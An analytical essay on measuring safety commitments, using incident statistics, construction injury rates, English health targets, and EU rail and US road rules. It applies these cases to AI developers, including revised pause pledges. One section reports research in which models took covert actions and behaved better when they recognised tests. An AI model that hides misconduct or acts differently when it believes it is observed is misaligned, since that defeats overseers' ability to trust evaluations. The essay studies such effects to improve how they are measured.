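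The goal on Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave, was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later. The company reported that it had done much of the work but had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That decision may have been sensible, but on a strict reading Anthropic partly missed the original goal, and the label "retired" understates this.

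Anthropic moved the date for the infrastructure goal ten days before it fell due, saying it preferred to put the resources into other security work. If evaluators score goals by their current dates, this change turns a miss into a success. The archive keeps the older versions with their dates, so readers can also score goals by the original dates. Evaluators should use the original dates and list every revision separately.

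OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish lists of dated safety goals comparable to Anthropic's. Comparing the companies by missed deadlines would therefore be unfair to Anthropic, because only a company that sets deadlines can miss them. A scorecard could correct for this by giving credit for setting a checkable goal as well as for meeting it.

### Revised pledges to pause

A company can also stay in compliance with its commitments by changing them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

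The argument for such a condition is that if one developer pauses alone, it leaves the most advanced models to rivals who may be less careful, so the pause might not make anyone safer. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute answered that if every developer waits for the others, the result is a race to the bottom. They called the revisions a "moving goalpost" and urged companies to treat pausing as a duty regardless of what competitors do.

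I don't expect either side to persuade the other, because they disagree about what rivals would do if one company stopped, and no major developer has tested this with a long unilateral pause. The effect on measurement is easier to judge. An evaluator could check the old pledge by looking at one company's risks and safeguards, but checking the new one also requires deciding whether that company has a significant lead. Since the lead in Epoch AI's index changes hands often and by small margins, the duty to pause could depend on noise in a competitor's score.

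Other developers have made similar changes. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, now allows the company to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, and that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

If an evaluator checks each company only against its current policy, the scorecard will miss all of these revisions. A company about to break a promise could pass by weakening it first. Scorecards should grade conduct against both the original promise and the current one, and report each revision separately.

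### What a grade measures

Only about five of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index concern how models behave or what harm they do. These are four sets of published safety tests and the new indicator on serious incidents. The others concern what companies do, promise and publish, as do all 30 indicators in the White House study.

Disclosure is useful because outsiders can't check anything without it. A company that discloses more may also be more careful, but neither scorecard tests whether companies with higher grades cause less harm per use. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed answering its survey among the progress highlights for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although answering a survey doesn't make a model safer.

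The current harms domain makes up one sixth of the index's overall score, which also limits how much harm can affect a grade. If Anthropic's models did so much damage that every reviewer failed the company in that domain, its score would fall by about 0.45, from a C+ to a C.

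## How safety can worsen while the indicator improves

An incident count is closer to harm than a scorecard grade is, but it usually treats all incidents as equal.

### Fewer incidents, more harm

Suppose a developer's incidents fall from 12 to 8 in a year, exactly meeting its target. One of the original 12 was severe (a death, for instance), but three of the later 8 were. If one severe incident counts as much as 100 ordinary ones, total harm has nearly tripled.

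| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 8 |
| Severe incidents among them | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted harm | 11 + 100 = 111 | 5 + 300 = 305 |

The weight of 100 is debatable, but harm has risen for any weight above 3. With a weight of w, harm is 11 + w before and 5 + 3w afterwards.

A multi-year average of the count doesn't measure severity any more than a single year's count does. An absolute target on the count makes the problem worse, because a count of 8 meets the target, and once the target is met nobody has much reason to ask what the eight incidents were.

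The obvious remedy is to set the target for weighted harm instead, but weighting adds a lot of noise. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the weighted total is

variance = Σ w²λ

where λ is the underlying rate of incidents with weight w. With 11 ordinary incidents and 1 severe one expected per year, the variance is 11 + 10,000, so the standard deviation is about 100 on an expected total of 111. The unweighted count has a standard deviation of 3.5 on an expected 12. The weighted total would need almost ten years of data to be as precise, relative to its size, as the unweighted count is in one year, and by then the developer would have replaced its models many times.

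A rise from one severe incident to three is weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed. If the rate were the same in both years, four severe incidents would still split 3 to 1 or more unevenly 62% of the time. The best countermeasure is therefore to publish severe incidents separately from the total and investigate each one. Investigators can find out what failed and whether it could fail again without needing a large sample.

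### Ten years without a disaster

For the rarest events, even a separate count will show only zeros. If the risk of a disaster is 2% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance is still 35%. An evaluator who at first considered the two risks equally likely would be only 70% confident in the lower one after ten years without a disaster. Reaching 95% would take 35 such years.

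If a developer's annual risk of a disaster rose from 2% to 10%, it would still have more than a one in three chance of reporting zero disasters over the next decade. In that case, its multi-year average would stay at zero, and it would meet a target of zero every year. The target is more misleading than the average because meeting it officially counts as success, even when there is no evidence of safety.

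A change that reduces ordinary incidents could also raise the risk of a disaster. Suppose a developer replaces its human reviewers with an automated filter that catches more routine problems but misses unusual ones that a person would have noticed. Incidents fall from 12 to 8 a year, but the yearly risk of a disaster rises from 2% to 10%. Preventing four incidents a year outweighs the added risk only if a disaster is less than 50 times as bad as an ordinary incident (4 / 0.08), and a disaster would be much worse than that.

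Near misses and failed safeguards can give earlier warning of disasters only if they have the same causes as disasters, and evaluators need to test that assumption.

### Injury rates and deaths in construction

The construction industry's rate of recordable injuries fell over a decade without a corresponding fall in its rate of deaths, according to the trade magazine ENR. This gave safety managers in industry reason to doubt their long-held assumption that minor and fatal injuries occur in fixed proportions and have the same causes, so that preventing cuts and sprains would also prevent deaths.

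*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) measures safety performance, using 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. TRIR is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, or about 100 full-time workers for a year. An injury is generally recordable if it needs more than first aid, so a cut that takes four stitches counts the same as a death. Near misses aren't counted, even when they could have killed someone. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and judge managers.

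In the study, the injury rate was "96% to 98% random". A company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, and changes in the rate had no detectable association with deaths.

Hallowell and colleagues explain the first result as meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. This doesn't mean that 96% of the variation between companies is luck. If a prediction had to match the exact figure, the test was very strict. Someone who knew that a company's underlying rate was 9 injuries a year would guess the year's count correctly at most 13% of the time. If the rate were 100 a year, the best guess would be right 4% of the time, even though chance would typically move the count by only 10%. Readers can't tell from the paper how close a prediction had to be, because the details of the method are left to a doctoral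 thesis.

The broader warning about noise is sound and doesn't depend on that percentage. One example in the paper compares a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with another that had 24 in 6 million hours. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8 injuries per 200,000 hours, so a client would probably hire the second company. But if both were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

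The finding on deaths is the most relevant to severity, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's confident wording suggests. Deaths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real association, and the paper reports neither the number of deaths nor a confidence interval for the association. The reported dataset size of 3.26 trillion hours also looks wrong. Over 15 years, that would mean about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies. A total of 3.26 billion hours would mean about 11,000 workers per company, which is far more plausible. Such an error may not affect the results, but it lowers confidence in the paper.

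*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, complicates the claim that injury rates are useless. It used injury records from 31 utility and construction companies and site assessments by the companies' own safety staff, whom the researchers had trained. Companies with lower injury rates in the past went on to hold better safety briefings and control more of the hazards that can kill, such as falls from height. Past injury rates would not have predicted these differences if they were almost pure noise. Companies that controlled more of these hazards also had fewer serious and fatal injuries over longer periods.

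These results have weaknesses too. Bayona and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 26 companies to detect a meaningful correlation, but they excluded five because observers agreed too little and three more as outliers. If no company was excluded for both reasons, 23 were left. The paper also uses a severity-weighted injury rate, which gives 100 points for a first-aid case and 1,500 for an injury that keeps someone off work. The published formula has no term for deaths, so a fatal accident would add nothing to a company's score.

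The two studies suggest that a count of minor incidents partly reflects how carefully a company works but may reveal little about its worst risks. The measure that did track serious injuries was a direct check of whether safeguards against specific deadly hazards were in place. An AI developer could similarly check how often its monitoring and access controls work when an agent attempts something dangerous. It could run these checks every week, which would also produce enough data to average.

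### Health targets in England

The mix of incidents can change without anyone intending to mislead. But once jobs and reputations depend on an indicator, people also have a reason to improve the figure directly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) documents how this happened in the English health service.

From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each public health care organisation in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. The reported figures soon improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 5.3% did. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the share was between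 10% and 22%.

Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Accurately recorded response times become gradually less common as they get longer, but the corrected ones had a spike at eight minutes. Staff at nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these adjustments followed established but incorrect procedures, while others looked deliberate.

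Others met targets by relabelling. Patients were supposed to get a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so some hospitals moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds. The eight-minute target covered only life-threatening calls, and ambulance services put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of their calls in this category. Two services with the same official result could therefore have been treating very different patients.

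The most harmful response was to move effort to whatever the government counted. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

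Targets still seem to have done some good. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted on an LSE page about the influence of Bevan's research, wrote that waiting times in England "duly fell, sharply and steadily". Patient surveys suggest a smaller improvement. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, while the official figure for the later year was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 19 points is hard to explain by faulty memory alone. Waits probably did get shorter, but by much less than the official figures indicated.

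In US construction, some of the recorded improvement in safety may have come from giving injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. Welch, Dong and colleagues found that the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by as much as 92% at the largest employers between 1988 and 1999. Meanwhile, the rate of injuries that led to restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers between 1990 and 2000. In Massachusetts, at least 14% of construction employers misclassified workers as independent contractors, whose injuries companies did not have to record. A count that covers both lost time and restricted duties, as TRIR does, doesn't fall when injuries move from one category to the other, but it still omits workers who are missing from the records.

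### How an AI developer could game each approach

The hypothetical developer had 10 incidents in year 8, against a limit of 8. If its own staff decide which incidents count as serious, they can meet the target by downgrading only two. They would have to downgrade six to lower a three-year average by two, so the average is harder to manipulate at the last minute.

The two approaches also create different incentives. A fixed target encourages what Bevan and Hood call threshold effects, in which organisations below the standard improve and those above it let their performance slip towards it. A target based on past performance encourages ratchet effects, in which a good result makes the next target harder, so managers avoid doing too well. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove on Soviet factories, where "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". If the invented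 developer had promised to stay below its recent average, its 5 incidents in year 7 would have made the promise harder to keep in the following years. Bevan and Hood point out that fixing either problem tends to worsen the other.

Their remedies apply to both approaches. They recommend regularly auditing the data behind the targets, making inspections somewhat unpredictable in what they check, and visiting in person. At the time, nobody systematically audited the English figures, even though the organisations being assessed supplied much of the data.

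Even a small random check can reveal misclassified incidents. Suppose a developer has classed 40 incidents as minor, but 4 of them should have been classed as serious. An outside auditor who re-examines 10 at random has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. With 20, the chance is 95%. The auditor should also look for a spike like the one in the ambulance data. If an incident counts as serious at $10,000 of damage and an unusual number of estimates fall between $9,000 and $10,000, someone is probably adjusting them.

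An audit like this can't find incidents that the developer never recorded, so it also needs independent sources such as user complaints and confidential reports from staff. It also doesn't stop a developer from shifting effort toward what is counted. A developer that has promised a low rate of harmful chatbot answers might take staff away from agent safety while keeping every record accurate. The best protection is to keep publishing some figures without targets, because if those figures worsen, they would show where the effort came from.

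### Models that recognise a test

Test scores can become misleading in a similar way even if nobody at the company intends it. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested and may then behave better than it does in ordinary use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, as models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, when they recognised a test than when they did not.

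A simple formula shows how this distorts a score. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured failure rate = a × (failure rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when unaware)

Suppose the model never fails when it is aware of being tested, and fails 6% of the time in ordinary use. If it is aware in 2% of test cases, the measured failure rate is 5.9%. If it is aware in 20.6% of them, the measured rate is 4.8%, an apparent improvement of about a fifth, although its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. With that increase in awareness, the real failure rate could even rise from 6% to 7.4% and the measured rate would stay at 5.9%.

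Awareness at that level can't by itself explain the largest improvements. The anti-scheming training in the same study reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. Awareness alone could produce that fall only if the model went from recognising no tests to recognising about 97% of them, and behaved perfectly in each one it recognised. The researchers still could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the fall. They measured awareness from what the model wrote while reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

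By 2026, evaluation awareness was high enough to limit what testers could conclude. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

Evaluation awareness can let a model meet a commitment's absolute limit on its failure rate in testing while exceeding that limit in use. A trend across models would be less affected if every model recognised the same share of tests, because much of the bias would cancel. When awareness rises from one model to the next, the trend will look better than it should. Running the test more often or averaging the results does not help, because the error is in the same direction every time.

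Developers should therefore publish the rate of evaluation awareness next to the score, with separate failure rates for cases where the model showed signs of recognising the test and cases where it didn't. The second rate is probably closer to the failure rate in use, but it is an imperfect estimate. Models are more likely to recognise crude test cases, so the remaining cases differ in other ways too, and in some of them the model will have recognised the test without showing it. Comparing test results with a sample of real conversations of the same kind is more reliable. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in a test and 4% in use, evaluators should judge the commitment on the 4%.

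### Baselines and windows chosen afterwards

A developer can also mislead people using only correct figures. By the end of year 8, the invented developer can compare its latest count of 10 with the count from any of seven earlier years.

| Baseline year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 14 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Change to year 8 | −29% | +11% | −17% | 0% | +67% | +11% | +100% |

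The developer can correctly announce a 29% reduction since year 1, and a critic can correctly reply that incidents have doubled since last year. A reader who hears only one of these claims will be badly misled.

Chance alone will often produce a worse earlier year to compare against. If a developer's underlying rate stays at 9 incidents a year for eight years, its latest count will be lower than at least one of the previous seven about 85% of the time. The worst of those seven years will have about 13 incidents on average, so an ordinary year with 9 will look like an improvement of almost a third by comparison.

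The developer can similarly choose how many years to average. In year 8, its average is 7.5 over two years, 8.0 over three, 7.5 over four and 8.0 over five, all of which meet the target. The count of 10 for year 8 alone misses the target, as do the averages over six, seven and eight years, which range from 8.7 to 9.4. A developer with a constant rate of 9 has a 46% chance of meeting a limit of 8 in a single year. If it can pick any window from one to five years after seeing the counts, that chance rises to about 61%.

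Comparisons with a baseline are the most vulnerable to this kind of selection, because the developer can choose both the baseline and the window. With an absolute target, the developer can still choose the window, as in the invented developer's vague promise.

The countermeasure is registration in advance. Before the period begins, the developer gives an outside body a dated, public plan that fixes every choice that could change the result:

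- what counts as an incident, and who decides
- the window, the baseline or target, and the formula
- the date on which the count closes
- the one indicator that decides whether the developer has kept its promise.

The invented developer could have settled most of the argument with one sentence, such as "the mean of years 6 to 8, as recorded on 30 June of year 9, will be no more than 8.0".

The developer has to set its plan before it sees the data. If it registers year 1 as its baseline at the end of year 4, it already knows that year 1 was the worst so far. Using the average of all the years recorded by then, 11.25, would leave it much less choice. If the developer later has a good reason to change the plan, such as a new kind of product causing incidents that the old definition doesn't cover, it should publish the result under both plans, at least for the first few years, so that readers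 can see how much of any improvement comes from the change.

Bevan and Hood argue that a completely specified target almost invites gaming, and they recommend making some of the details public only afterwards. This conflicts with registration unless the developer publishes the formula in advance but can't predict the checks. For example, the plan could describe a lottery that an auditor will run after the year ends to choose which incidents to re-examine.

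## Rules that combine both: European railways and US roads

European railways and US roads have had plans of this kind for years. In both cases, the regulator fixed the formula and the averaging window before the data came in, and it compares a multi-year average with a limit.

### How the railway rule works

The railway rule comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009), which is still in force. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) applies it every year to check that no member state's railways become less safe. The check covers six groups in each country: passengers, staff, people using level crossings, trespassers, others, and society as a whole. The indicator is harm divided by exposure. ERA measures harm as the number of deaths plus a tenth of the number of serious injuries, and exposure as the distance that trains travelled.

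Every country has its own limit in each group, called the national reference value. The current values are weighted averages of the country's results for 2004 to 2009, so they are baselines that serve as absolute targets in law. The Commission also set a ceiling for all countries, equal to the highest national value or ten times the European average, whichever is lower. *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST*, ERA's own review of the rule, found that no country had a reference value above ten times the average, so the ceiling has had no effect. Even a ceiling of five times the average would have affected only one to five countries in each group.

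ERA then goes through four steps.

1. It compares the reference value with the latest year and with a weighted average of the last five years. If either is within the limit, the country passes.
2. If both are above the limit, the country still passes if the weighted average is no more than 20% over. If it is further over, ERA asks about the worst accident of the period. If that accident was worse than any in the reference years, ERA removes it and recalculates.
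3. If the country still fails, ERA checks whether this is its first such failure in three years.
4. ERA also checks whether the number of significant accidents per train-kilometre has risen by more than Poisson noise would explain.

The last two steps decide the verdict.

| | Accidents stable or falling | Accidents significantly up |
|---|---|---|
| First failure in three years | Acceptable | Possible deterioration |
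| Repeated failure | Possible deterioration | Probable deterioration |

After a "possible deterioration" the country has to send the Commission a report on the likely causes. After a "probable deterioration" it also has to submit a plan for improvement, "if appropriate".

Almost every step gives the country another chance to pass. The first step is the most lenient, because one good year is enough, however bad the average. An AI developer with an underlying rate of 12 incidents a year and a limit of 8 would pass 16% of the time on its latest year alone. The fourth step is better designed. Casualties depend heavily on whether a crash happens to involve a full train, so the number of accidents is a useful second indicator.

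### Why a disastrous year nearly disappears

The five-year average in the railway rule gives less weight to years that are far from the mean. If x̄ is the plain mean and x_i is the result for year i, then

w_i = 1 / |x_i − x̄|

weighted average = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i

The rule treats any distance smaller than 1% of the mean as 1%, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a country's results are 5, 5, 6, 4 and 30, which have a plain mean of 10.

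| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Distance from 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The weights add up to 0.867 and the weighted results to 5.67, so the weighted average is 6.5. The disastrous year has 6% of the total weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. If the other four years had equal results, the disastrous year's share would be exactly 1/17, however many people died that year.

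The formula can be rewritten to show what it does. Multiplying each year's distance from the mean by its weight gives +1 for a year above the mean and −1 for a year below it, so (apart from the 1% rule)

weighted average = x̄ + (years above the mean − years below it) / Σ w_i

One terrible year in five pulls the mean above the other four, and the formula then adjusts downwards because more years are below the mean than above it. The formula discounts two terrible years less. For 5, 5, 5, 30 and 30, the weighted average is 12.7, not far below the plain mean of 15.

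The formula is designed this way because a country with few crashes can have one that kills dozens of people without its railways having become less safe, and a plain average would count that crash against it for five years. But a worse result can also lower the weighted average, which is hard to defend. For results of 4, 4, 4, 9 and 24, the weighted average is 8.8. If the last year is 35 instead of 24, the average falls to 7.9, because the mean moves away from the 9, which then loses most of its weight. With a reference value of 8, the country would fail the first step with 24 and pass it with 35.

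The second step can remove a disaster altogether, but only if it was worse than any accident in the reference years. Spain seems to show the combined effect. ERA (2024) says the 2013 derailment at Santiago de Compostela left Spain with one of the highest passenger death rates in Europe over ten years. Yet ERA lists no deterioration in Spain for any year from 2013 to 2017, when the derailment was in the five-year window. It doesn't say whether Spain passed because of the weighting, the removal of the worst accident or a good latest year, any of which could have been enough.

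ERA flagged 17 countries at least once for the years 2008 to 2022, but never Greece. In February 2023 a train collision at Tempi killed 57 people. Casualty statistics could hardly have predicted that collision, but in 2020 to 2022 Greece already had the third-highest rate of railway deaths in the EU. The rule mainly compares a country with its own past, so a country that was always dangerous can pass.

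### What happened after a bad verdict

According to its evaluation, ERA flagged 74 possible or probable deteriorations from 2010 to 2020, or 47 if each country is counted at most once a year. Of those 47, 31 were from 2014 to 2019, and each should have led to a report to the Commission. ERA could recover only 17 of the reports. Some of the others may be lost, but ERA concluded that in some cases nobody wrote a report or asked for one.

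Of the 17 reports, some only a page long, 13 blamed the method at least in part, and 10 concluded that safety had not deteriorated. The countries had an interest in that conclusion, but ERA says the method's critics were often right. Still, people seem to have trusted the method less when its results were unfavourable to them than they did in general. Three years before the evaluation, ERA had consulted 19 organisations, mostly national safety authorities, and all but one of those that responded had called the method accurate.

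The verdicts rarely led to action. Countries described many safety measures in their reports, but most had other causes and often came before the assessment. In ERA's interviews, only one country said outright that a bad result had brought more money for safety. ERA also ran a programme in 2014 and 2015 for countries with poor reference values, and by 2020 it had no evidence that safety had improved more there than elsewhere.

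ERA estimates that the rule costs well under €100,000 a year in total for everyone involved. It puts the cost of one railway death at €3.3 million, so the rule would pay for itself by preventing one death every 33 years. In most countries, the rule is the only numerical target for railway safety.

### Reference values from 2004 to 2009

The law requires regular updates of the targets, but the Commission has not adopted a new set since 2012. Railways have become much safer since the 2004–2009 period, so the old limits are now easy to meet. The invented AI developer's limit would also become easy to meet if its reference value were 11.7, its average for years 1 to 3. The 20% tolerance would let it pass with an average of up to 14 incidents a year. It could cut its rate to 6 and then let it double to 12 without ever failing.

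Old data can also produce false alarms. The reference values use figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, while ERA now uses indicators that national authorities report to it directly. The two sources sort victims into groups differently. ERA's *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2023) flagged Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia for the group "others", and Slovakia for staff as well. ERA warned that the change of source particularly affects results for "others", and that some countries had under-reported this group in the reference years. Some of the four countries may therefore have been flagged because their reporting improved.

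To see how much the old reference values matter, ERA repeated the first two steps of its 2020 assessment with values from 2013 to 2017. The old values gave 11 failures and the newer ones gave 31, with only 3 failures appearing in both sets. ERA calls this evidence of the "distorting impact" of outdated values.

That is partly right, but the comparison has a weakness of its own. The 2020 assessment covered 2014 to 2018, so it shared four of its five years with the newer reference period. With plain averages, only the difference between 2018 and 2013 would matter, and a country would exceed the 20% tolerance only if

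x_2018 − x_2013 > average of 2013 to 2017

That would take a dramatic change in a large group but can take only a single accident in a small one. The failures fit this explanation, since 24 of the 31 were for passengers or staff and only one was for society as a whole. Many of the new failures therefore probably reflect noise in small numbers rather than deteriorations that the old values had hidden. ERA notes that the later steps would have cleared some of them.

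New values would thus worsen another problem. ERA found that countries with few casualties are more likely to fail, and the Poisson model explains why. Suppose the reference value equals the true rate and the average is unweighted. Chance alone then pushes the five-year average more than 20% above the reference value in 24% of years at a constant rate of 1 a year, and in 8% at a constant rate of 9. A fixed percentage is the wrong tolerance for groups of such different sizes. A Poisson bound, which the rule already uses in its fourth step, would adjust to the size of the count.

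ERA recommends updating the reference values automatically every year, for example by using data from the six years before the five under assessment. This would keep the values recent but let a slow decline in safety go unnoticed. If harm rose by 3% a year, each five-year average would be about 18% above the average for the previous six years, which is always within the tolerance. After 20 years the rate would be 81% higher. Reference values that can fall but never rise would prevent this, although one lucky period would then leave a country with a very strict limit.

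### Assessments and reform since then

ERA reported that significant accidents in the EU rose by 12% to 1,569 in 2022, and deaths rose by 18% to 805. Both increases are about three standard deviations under the Poisson model. They were largely a return to earlier levels, because the pandemic had made 2021 unusually quiet. The official verdict for the EU as a whole was still "acceptable", and ERA flagged only four possible deteriorations among individual countries.

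ERA still uses the old values. Its *Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2023 and therefore includes the Tempi collision, is the fourteenth assessment to use the second set of reference values. Alongside the 2026 edition, the agency again lists "outdated NRVs" among the known weaknesses.

The main reform is a new method for assessing individual railway companies, with a shared system for reporting incidents across the EU. It should give faster and more detailed results than yearly casualty figures for whole countries. Work on it began in 2019. In December 2025, eleven rail associations sent the Commission a letter about the method, *Sector stakeholder view on the forthcoming adoption of the CSM ASLP* (2025), but experts were still discussing a draft in the summer of 2026, according to meeting notes by Transportstyrelsen (2026), Sweden's transport agency.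 The EU's transport commissioner has promised further proposals on rail safety for the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Apóstolos Tzitzikóstas announces railway safety proposals in second half of 2026* (2026).

### How the US road rule works

The US rule is simpler. Since 2016 the Federal Highway Administration has judged each state on five measures, all of them plain five-year averages:

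- deaths
- deaths per 100 million vehicle miles
- serious injuries
- serious injuries per 100 million vehicle miles
- deaths and serious injuries among people outside motor vehicles, mainly pedestrians and cyclists.

A state passes if at least four of the five measures meet their targets or are better than their baselines. Each baseline is the five-year average ending the year before the state set the target. A state that fails must reserve a set amount of its federal money for safety projects and submit a plan for using it. This consequence is stronger than the European one because it changes how the state spends its money whether or not anyone follows up.

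States usually set a target in the year before it applies, so the baseline ends two years before the target year. The two averages then share three years, which cancel out. For a target year Y, the average is better than the baseline only if

x_Y + x_(Y−1) < x_(Y−5) + x_(Y−6)

In other words, the state needs fewer deaths in the two newest years than in the two oldest of the seven. If nothing has changed, it has about an even chance of passing. The comparison is about as noisy as any comparison of two years with two others, even though it appears to use seven years of data.

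The five measures are also far from independent. Deaths and deaths per mile usually move together, as do injuries and injuries per mile, so a state whose deaths rise will often fail two measures at once. The measure for pedestrians and cyclists is not paired with another in this way, and a state can fail it every year and still pass overall if it passes the other four. In Kansas, serious injuries in this group rose for four years in a row, but the state could have passed throughout that time if drivers and passengers had become safer.

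Requiring states to pass on four measures does have one advantage when traffic is growing. If deaths rise but travel rises faster, the state passes on the death rate and fails on the death count. Together, the two results show that total harm has gone up even though the rate has fallen, which neither measure would show alone.

### Targets that allow more deaths

States choose their own targets without needing approval from the Federal Highway Administration. The 2016 rule allowed a state to set a target above its current number of deaths, and some states did. They could defend this as an honest forecast, since a growing population and more driving can raise deaths even when a state spends its safety money well. But a state that has averaged 500 deaths and expects 520 can set a target of 530, record 525 and be credited with meeting it.

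The baseline does not guard against lenient targets, because a state can pass by meeting either the target or the baseline. If the rule required both, a lenient target would not help a state pass.

Congress addressed part of this problem in 2021, five years after the rule. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act requires the targets that states submit for federal highway safety grants to show constant or improved performance. Those grants share three targets with the road rule (deaths, deaths per mile and serious injuries), so states can no longer plan for these to get worse. An AI developer that sets its own target can still plan for worse performance, as the states could, and a legislature is unlikely to notice for some time.

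### The rejected trend line

The Federal Highway Administration first proposed a statistical test instead of the comparison with a baseline, but dropped the test from the final rule. The agency would have drawn a trend line through a state's past averages, extended it to the target year and accepted any result within a prediction interval, the range in which a new value should usually fall if the trend continues.

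The interval was a reasonable idea because states with few deaths can miss a target by chance. The final rule doesn't allow for this, and fails a state that is one death over both its target and its baseline. But a trend line assumes that past changes will continue, even when deaths are rising. If a state's average had risen from 100 deaths to 104, 108, 112 and 116, the line would predict 120. A state with 120 deaths would then have made "significant progress" even though its deaths had kept rising at the same rate.

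The interval would also have been unreliable, because successive five-year averages share four of their five years. The invented developer's five-year averages for years 5, 6 and 7 are 10.2, 9.2 and 8.4, which lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending that line to year 8 gives a prediction of 7.5, with a 70% prediction interval of 7.2 to 7.8 under the usual formula. The actual average is 8.0, which is above the interval, so the developer would be judged worse than its trend.

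That interval is much too narrow. With Poisson noise and a rate of 9, the newest year's count alone typically moves the five-year average by 3/5, or 0.6, in either direction. The formula gives a margin of only 0.3 because it treats the averages as independent and they scatter little around the line. Adding more averages would make the estimate steadier but would not make them independent. A test on the yearly counts would have avoided this problem, but for a small state it would have missed most real changes. Dropping the trend line seems right, even though its replacement makes no allowance for chance.

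### Both rules applied to the invented developer

In years 4 to 8 the invented developer had 10, 6, 9, 5 and 10 incidents. Suppose its limit of 8 is both the railway reference value and the road target. The plain average is 8.0. For the railway average, the distances from 8 are 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.33 and 0.5, which add up to 2.83. Each weight times its distance is 1, so with three years above 8 and two below, the railway average is 8 + 1/2.83, or 8.35.

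| | Railway rule | Road rule, one measure |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year average | 8.35 | 8.0 |
| Limit | 8, or 9.6 with the tolerance | 8, or below the baseline of 9.2 |
| Verdict for year 8 | Acceptable, at the second step | Target met |

The developer passes under both rules even though its latest count is above the limit. The rules give different results when safety gets worse. Suppose that, as in the CUSUM example, the developer has an underlying rate that rises to 12 after year 8 and records 12, 13, 11 and 14 incidents.

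| Year | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway average | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| Railway verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable, first failure | Possible deterioration or worse | Possible deterioration or worse |
| Road average | 8.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Road baseline | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Road verdict | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The railway verdict for year 10 assumes that the fourth step finds no significant rise. The road rule reacts two years sooner but raises many more false alarms. If the rate had stayed at exactly 8, the developer would have failed the road rule in about a third of years and, with a plain average, exceeded the railway tolerance in fewer than one in ten.

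The railway rule is even slower in practice. ERA's deadline is 31 March of the second year after the latest year in the data, so the public might not learn of the "possible deterioration" from year 11 until March of year 13. By then the higher rate would have lasted more than four years.

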